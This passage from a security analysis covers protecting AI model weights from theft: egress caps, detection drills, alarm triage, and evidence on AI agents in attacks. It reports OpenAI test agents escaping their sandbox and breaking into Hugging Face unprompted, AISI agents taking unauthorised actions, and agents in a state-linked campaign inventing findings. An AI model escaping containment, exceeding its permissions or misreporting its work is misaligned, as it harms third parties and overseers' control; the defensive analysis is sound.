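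Guards have far less time to respond to a physical intrusion. For the secure areas around weight enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues require guards to respond to alarms within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible outside containers, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away. In 15 minutes, the hypothetical site's capped link could carry about 2 GB, while an uncapped gigabit link could carry 112 GB.

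### Who may cut off customers

The person on duty should have written authority to close the connection, because trying to reach an executive at night could use up most of a six-hour deadline. The company also has to accept that this employee will sometimes be wrong. If it punishes someone for an unnecessary shutdown, the next person will probably wait for more proof.

For the many alarms that don't justify closing the whole site, Rinberg and colleagues suggest a graduated response. The company first reduces how much the suspected users or systems can send, then isolates and investigates machines that keep producing suspicious output. Staff contact the users involved, who may have an innocent explanation. If related alarms appear on several systems, the company treats them as a wider incident. Rinberg and colleagues recommend pairing the lower limits with identity checks, because otherwise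 a thief could get around them by opening more accounts.

These steps suit a slow leak better than a theft that could finish in 2.5 days. For a fast transfer, the company could start by automatically lowering the cap from 200 GB to 110 GB a day, just above its average customer traffic. Some customers would have to wait at busy times. A thief using only the spare capacity would get 10 GB a day instead of 100 GB, giving staff more time to investigate.

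### What automatic cut-offs cost

An automatic cut-off acts without waiting for a person to respond, but it also acts on false alarms. The detector in the earlier example raises about 3,650 false alarms a year. If each one closed the hypothetical site for half an hour, the site would be down for 1,825 hours, about a fifth of the year. A detector with 36 false alarms a year would cause 18 hours of downtime. That is still too much for a company that promises 99.9 percent availability, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year.

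Isolating only the suspected machine causes much less disruption. If the site has 100 servers and each of the 36 false alarms isolates one of them for half an hour, the capacity lost in a year equals about 11 minutes of downtime for the whole site. Isolation works only if the alarm identifies the right machine and the intruder doesn't control the others.

The company can also let a small amount of flagged traffic through. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculated that if a company let out 100 MB of flagged answers a day, a thief would need 20,000 days to move 2 TB that way. The 500 GB copy would take 5,000 days, or almost 14 years. The invented site sends a billion answers a day at about 1 kilobyte each, so 100 MB covers 100,000 answers. The filter could therefore wrongly flag one answer in 10,000, and the company could still send them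 all. The allowance limits only flagged answers, so the company still needs other checks for data hidden in answers that pass the filter.

It seems reasonable to reserve a full automatic shutdown for alarms that nobody handles. The system could block outbound traffic if excess traffic passes 50 GB and nobody reviews the alarm within a few hours. The main drawback is that an intruder could set off alarms on purpose to take the service offline. The company therefore needs a quick way to restore service through a separate, clean set of servers, with two people approving the reconnection.

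### What an interrupted theft leaves behind

The formula counts a theft as a failure if the company stops it before it finishes. That is reasonable if half a model is almost worthless, as Brown and colleagues assume. One of their experiments suggests that individual parts can be useful. They recovered one layer of a small model and got it working inside a weaker model after only tens of training steps. Recovering all the layers together was much harder. The experiment didn't test how useful an incomplete model would be.

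A partial copy also gives the thief a head start on another attempt. If the company cuts the link after 400 GB of the invented model has left, then reopens it with the same weights and the same cap, the remaining 100 GB would take only 12 hours at the full rate. The company would then have 12 hours to stop the theft instead of the original 60.

The company should keep a permanent total of the data it may have lost and subtract that total when it calculates the next deadline. Before reopening the connection, it has to remove the intruder and find out which route the data took. Replacing the model with a newly trained one restores the full deadline, because pieces of the old weights won't complete the new model. Few companies would replace a model after losing a small fraction of its weights, but it may be sensible if most of a copy has been taken and a successor is nearly ready.

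### Measuring the daily chance with dummy files

A company can estimate its own p by staging thefts of harmless files. A small group sends random numbers from inside the enclave to a machine that the company owns, without warning the staff on duty. For each drill, the company should record when the staff noticed the transfer, when they confirmed it and when they cut the link.

The simplest estimate is

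p = number of drills noticed ÷ total days that all the drills ran

Suppose the company runs ten drills at 5 GB a day and stops each after 20 days if nobody has noticed. Staff notice six of them, after a combined 50 days, and miss the other four, which run for a combined 80 days. The estimated detection rate is 6 ÷ 130, or about 4.6 percent a day, which gives a 99 percent chance of stopping a 100-day theft. Because the estimate rests on only six detections, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 1.7 percent a day, which would lower that chance to about 82 percent.

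For short thefts, it is easier to count how often staff cut the link before the whole dummy copy leaves. A company that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of succeeding in ten drills in a row. To be 95 percent confident of stopping at least nine thefts in ten, it would need 29 successful drills and no failures. Few companies will run that many full-length drills, so most should be cautious about a perfect record over a handful.

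The drills should vary in speed, route and time of day, and include weekends. A drill that fills the whole link would interrupt customers, so the company can instead send dummy data through the spare capacity at 100 GB a day. At that rate, the full 500 GB takes five days. Each speed and route needs its own estimate, because an average could hide a connection that nobody monitors.

Drills can underestimate or overestimate the chance of stopping a real theft. They can underestimate it because a dummy file doesn't produce the unusual reads of weight files or the compression work that might reveal a real thief earlier. They can also overestimate it, since a skilled intruder may study the monitoring and adapt to it, which a simple drill doesn't simulate. A company can make the estimate more accurate by asking an independent team to plan some of the drills and by repeating the drills after each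 major change to the network.

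## Judging which parts an AI agent could carry out

An AI agent, which operates other software and chooses each step based on the results of the previous one, could do some of the work of getting a model's weights out of a network. How much it would help depends on what slows down each part of that work.

Much of the work is skilled labour. Someone has to find the right files, write scripts to copy them, track which pieces have arrived and reassemble them. Few people can do all this in an unfamiliar network, and an agent could take over part of it.

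The cap limits the transfer to 200 GB a day at the invented site, whether an expert, an agent or a simple script sends the data. An agent might help shrink the copy, but a company that planned for the smallest useful copy has already allowed for this. An agent could also look for an exit that bypasses the cap, as a human intruder would.

The rest depends on outside resources and judgement, and agents can hardly help with some of it. The thief needs somewhere to receive the data, sometimes customer accounts, and eventually hardware that can run the model. Somebody also has to decide what to take and judge from the defenders' behaviour whether they have noticed.

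### How much time an agent saves

If an agent speeds up only the labour, the length of the whole theft is

total time = labour time ÷ speed-up + size of the copy ÷ transfer rate

Suppose a team of people would need ten days to find, compress and stage the 500 GB copy, and an agent does it ten times as fast. The pattern in the table doesn't depend on the exact values of these two assumptions.

| Way out | Transfer alone | Whole theft, people | Whole theft, agent |
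|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped 1-gigabit link | 67 minutes | 10 days | 25 hours |
| Link capped at 200 GB a day | 2.5 days | 12.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Hidden in the model's answers | 100 days | 110 days | 101 days |

The agent helps the thief most against a company with no egress limit, where the thief's labour caused nearly all the delay. It shortens the theft by 8 percent when the company limits egress and also checks its model's outputs.

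A slow transfer is mostly waiting, which ordinary software can already handle. Backup programs have long been able to send a piece of a file, check that it arrived and try again if it didn't. APT1's ten-month theft took place long before language models could operate a computer. An agent would be useful mainly when something unexpected, such as a changed password, would otherwise stop the transfer until a person looked at it.

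Faster labour also gives the company less time to notice the theft. With a 5 percent chance of detection each day, the company would stop a 12.5-day theft 47 percent of the time and a 3.5-day theft only 16 percent of the time. The 16 percent figure assumes that a day of the agent's work is no more conspicuous than a day of a person's. But the agent makes the same unusual file reads and new connections in a tenth of the time. If each one is still as likely to reveal the theft, the chance of detection stays at 47 percent. The 16 percent figure is more accurate for a company that relies on somebody checking the logs once a day, and the 47 percent figure for one whose systems raise an alarm at each unusual event.

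### Tests on simulated networks

The most relevant test of agents so far is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as 32 steps that would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit.

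AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version is better at The Last Ones. A model with a 45 percent chance of success on each attempt would have about a one in four chance of succeeding three or fewer times in ten, and about the same chance of succeeding six or more times. The longer trend is much clearer, since two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner tasks.

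The range's objective resembles a weight thief's. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, describes it as exfiltrating sensitive data from a protected internal database that the agent can reach only by working through several other machines. But the agent starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system, and it plans ranges with monitoring and real-time response. The score measures progress through the attack, not the amount of data that leaves, so finishing the range doesn't show that an agent could move terabytes.

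In *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), the language model only chooses the next task in an attack, such as scanning the network or copying data, and ordinary programs carry it out. This separation makes it easier to see what the model contributes. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The goal was to exfiltrate data files in ten networks and to take control of important machines in the other 30.

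With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, the system reached at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks. When the same model had to write its own commands, it did so in only 3. The successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 each. In a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the system took data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

A network counted as a success if the system reached one target in any of five trials. It reached every target in only nine networks, and in some of the others the model stopped after the first. A weight thief can't stop early, because the thief needs the whole model. Singer and colleagues also tried replacing the ordinary programs with agents based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. When they replaced all the programs at once, the system failed on all three networks they tested. So in the main results, ordinary code did the copying,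 and the language model chose what to copy and from where.

Newer models depend less on special programs. Anthropic compared two of its models on the Equifax simulation with only standard tools. Sonnet 3.5 gave up before finding the target machines, while Sonnet 4.5 exfiltrated data in 2 of 5 trials. Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on 5 of 9 networks without the special programs. Schneier, in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic as claiming that Sonnet 4.5 can take all the simulated personal data, but Anthropic's step-by-step comparison lists only "2+ database files" for that model. None of these networks had active defenders.

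Tests with people suggest that the skill needed to direct such an attack is falling. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by AISI, in which 157 participants attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Access to AI chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

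In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to an agent, using models that were publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a program had frozen. One model also saved time by building on what a different model had left behind in a system it had broken into earlier. This is another reason not to reopen a connection until everything an intruder installed has been removed.

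### What GTG-1002 left to people

Agents have also stolen data from real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and links it to the Chinese state. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at request rates no human could match.

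The agents had the most independence in handling stolen data. At one technology company, they searched databases, extracted the contents, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example of such an operation, the agents worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. The agents also kept written records of what they had found and taken, which allowed the group to resume after interruptions and hand work between operators. A thief moving thousands of pieces of a model over several weeks would need the same kind of record.

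People still chose the targets, approved the step from exploring a network to attacking it, and made the final decisions about which data to exfiltrate and keep. They supervised Claude partly because it often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For instance, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery.

Such mistakes would hurt a weight thief more the longer they went unnoticed. A wrong password fails immediately, but if an agent mistook an old training checkpoint for the current model, the thief might not find out until the whole copy had arrived, days or months later. Ordinary software can check that every piece arrived intact, but not that the pieces belong to the right model.

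Anthropic noticed the campaign because the attackers were running their agents on its service. A thief who rents a commercial model risks discovery by the model's provider as well as by the victim. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids the risk of discovery by a provider. Anthropic's account is limited evidence about the theft of large files, because it doesn't include how much data the group took.

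### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the file-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, and from 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the tests.

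Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident with Greenblatt, who had proposed upload limits in 2024. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent did much of the coordination, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Together, the agents reached some goals that none could have reached alone.

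The agents took little data compared with the size of a model. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories, a 16 MB archive and a 731 MB file, along with passwords and database extracts. They encrypted the 16 MB archive and split it into five parts before uploading it elsewhere, which is staging and splitting on a very small scale. Under the invented site's cap, the 731 MB file would get out in about five minutes, but the smallest useful copy of the model is nearly 700 times as large.

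The agents set off several alarms before anyone understood what they were doing. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged their activity inside the research network, but the staff on call traced it to a test and advised that it could continue. On 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that the software service failed. The next day, investigators found that someone had gained administrator access to the service. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

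The agents were on the internet by the next day. An alarm on 19 July about other activity inside OpenAI's systems led to their discovery. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. In the 11 days from 8 to 19 July, the invented site's capped link could carry 2.2 TB, more than four copies of the model. A response that slow would miss the 60-hour deadline by more than a week. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

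A smaller incident at AISI went better. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The invented site's capped link could carry about 8 GB in that time. The hour doesn't include the time before anyone noticed, but the incident shows that monitoring outbound traffic can expose an agent whose actions nobody had anticipated.

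### Accounts, storage and hardware

Lack of storage is unlikely to stop a thief, since 500 GB fits on a cheap drive. The Hugging Face agents found their own storage. OpenAI reports that they kept files and tools in a stranger's account on another company's service, using a password that was already public. They also used public pages on Hugging Face. This worked for megabyte-sized files, but an account's owner would be more likely to notice hundreds of gigabytes.

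Customer accounts are harder to get in bulk. A thief who hides weights in a model's answers needs to receive a large share of those answers, which takes many accounts. Brown and colleagues assumed 200,000 in their scenario. An agent can fill in registration forms, but it can't supply 200,000 verified identities or means of payment. So a company that checks the identities of its larger customers keeps much of its protection against this kind of theft, however capable agents become.

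Hardware is a similar obstacle. Running even the 500 GB copy takes that much memory, and retraining it takes far more computing power than running it. An agent could write the software for both, but the thief would still have to rent or own the processors.

The least tested ability is judging the defender's reactions. A connection may slow down because of heavy traffic or because an investigator has lowered the cap. A thief who guesses wrong could abandon a theft nobody had noticed or continue one that somebody was watching. The simulated networks had no defenders who reacted to the agent, and in the GTG-1002 campaign people made the most important decisions.

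### The tasks one by one

None of these tests or incidents involved an agent moving terabyte-scale weights out of a defended network. AISI published the RepliBench benchmark in April 2025 to detect whether models were becoming able to replicate themselves, which would require copying weights. But RepliBench appeared a year before Mythos Preview, so its original results can't show what current agents can do.

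In the table, "demonstrated" means that an agent has done the task somewhere, usually on a network with weaker defences than a weight enclave.

| Task | Status | Best evidence | Defence that still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding valuable files | Demonstrated | Simulated networks, GTG-1002 | Isolated enclave, storage access logs |
| Keeping records and handing over work | Demonstrated | GTG-1002 | Running totals of outward traffic |
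| Sending out files under 1 GB | Demonstrated | Hugging Face incident | Access controls, encryption, DLP |
| Staging and splitting a large copy | Partly demonstrated | Hugging Face incident, with a 16 MB archive | Inventory of large directories |
| Getting accounts and storage | Partly demonstrated | Hugging Face incident, with an exposed account | Approved destinations, identity checks |
| Compressing a frontier model inside the victim's network | Not shown | None | Signed programs only, processor-use records |
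| Sending 500 GB faster than the cap allows | Not shown | None | Hardware cap |
| Keeping a transfer going for weeks against active defenders | Not shown | None, as the test networks had no defenders | Running totals, realistic drills |
| Judging whether the defenders have noticed | Not shown | None, as people made the main decisions for GTG-1002 | Independent monitoring systems |
| Reassembling and running the stolen model | Not shown | None | None, once the data has left |

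Some of the tasks marked "not shown" are likely to stay that way longer than others. Compressing a model and reassembling it are ordinary engineering tasks with published methods, so a company should expect agents to manage them soon if they can't already. The ranges that AISI plans would be the place to test whether agents can keep a transfer going against defenders. Sending data faster than a hardware cap allows will stay impossible unless the thief finds a route out that the cap doesn't cover.

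### Whether weaker attackers become dangerous

One view is that agents let weak attackers do what only strong ones could before. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group of Chinese undergraduates produced tools for breaking into software. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity, questions the old assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous the attacker is.

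This evidence comes largely from a company describing its own product. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview can do, and some point to GPT-5.5, which does about as well on a range of tests. AISI's results support the comparison, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did. But this should hardly reassure a defender, because it means at least two companies have such a model.

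The opposing view is that agents are too noisy and error-prone for a long theft, and that they can't get around a physical cap. The Hugging Face agents crashed the service they depended on, and GTG-1002's agents invented results. But a company shouldn't count on agents being noisy. AISI's range didn't penalize agents for setting off alarms, so its results can't show how they would behave if it did. OpenAI's experience also shows that noise helps only if people act on the alarms. The cap is the stronger part of the argument because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

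RAND defines its security levels by the attacker, and attackers differ in more than skill. A criminal group that uses agents may gain the skills of a much stronger group, but it doesn't gain an employee inside the company or a cluster for retraining the model. Moving every attacker up one level would therefore overstate the effect of agents. A company would do better to identify which of its defences work only because attackers lack skill or time, such as a confusing network layout or undocumented file formats. A hardware cap and two-person approval don't depend on attackers lacking either.

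Agents can also raise the risk by letting more people attempt a theft, even if no single attempt becomes more likely to succeed. Suppose the invented company faces one serious attempt every ten years and stops 90 percent of attempts. Its chance of losing the model is then 1 percent a year. If agents raise the number of attempts to one a year, the risk rises to 10 percent a year, and the company has to stop 99 percent of attempts to bring it back to 1 percent.

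Stopping 90 percent of five-day thefts requires a 37 percent chance of detection each day, and stopping 99 percent requires 60 percent. The company could also stop 99 percent by keeping the daily chance at 37 percent and making the theft last ten days. If the thief uses only the site's spare capacity, halving that capacity would achieve this, provided that detection works as well at the lower transfer rate. A company that expects more attempts therefore has a good reason to tighten its egress cap, even though agents can't send data out any faster than people can under the same cap.

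### AI that sorts the defender's alarms

Defenders have the same labour shortage as thieves, and agents can relieve it. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 case, and the company recommends that other security teams experiment with using AI to detect and respond to threats. METR used AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable", for much of its analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts of the Hugging Face agents' work. The whole investigation used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

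AI can also look for weaknesses before a thief does. AISI used models to search for mistakes in how a shared computing system was set up. One model found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user access other people's work and data. This cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A company could use the same approach to look for forgotten connections that bypass its egress limit.

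The most direct use against weight theft is triage, deciding which alarms a person should look at first. The invented company's detector raises about 3,650 false alarms a year and 9 true ones, roughly one true alarm in 400. If a model examined each alarm and closed 90 percent of the false ones, but also 5 percent of the true ones, people would see about one alarm a day instead of ten, and one in 44 would be true. The analyst's daily work would fall from five hours to half an hour.

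Nobody has published such error rates for weight theft, and an average would not show the main danger, which is that the model closes every alarm from the same theft. If its mistakes are independent, it will almost never close all nine. But if it mistakes the transfer for a nightly backup, it may make the same mistake nine times. Having people recheck a random 5 percent of the closed alarms would catch at least one of the nine only 37 percent of the time. It is safer to let the model rank the alarms but not close any, and to send any alarm from the running total straight to a person, whatever the model concludes.

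The model should also work from byte counts recorded at the gateway wherever possible, because file names and server logs can contain text written by an intruder that might mislead the model.

Triage could help most by speeding up the response, because most data thefts happen outside business hours. A model can examine an alarm within minutes and wake the person on duty. The company could also let the model lower the cap temporarily while that person investigates. It shouldn't let the model raise the cap or approve an exception, because an intruder who misled the model could then get the weights out.
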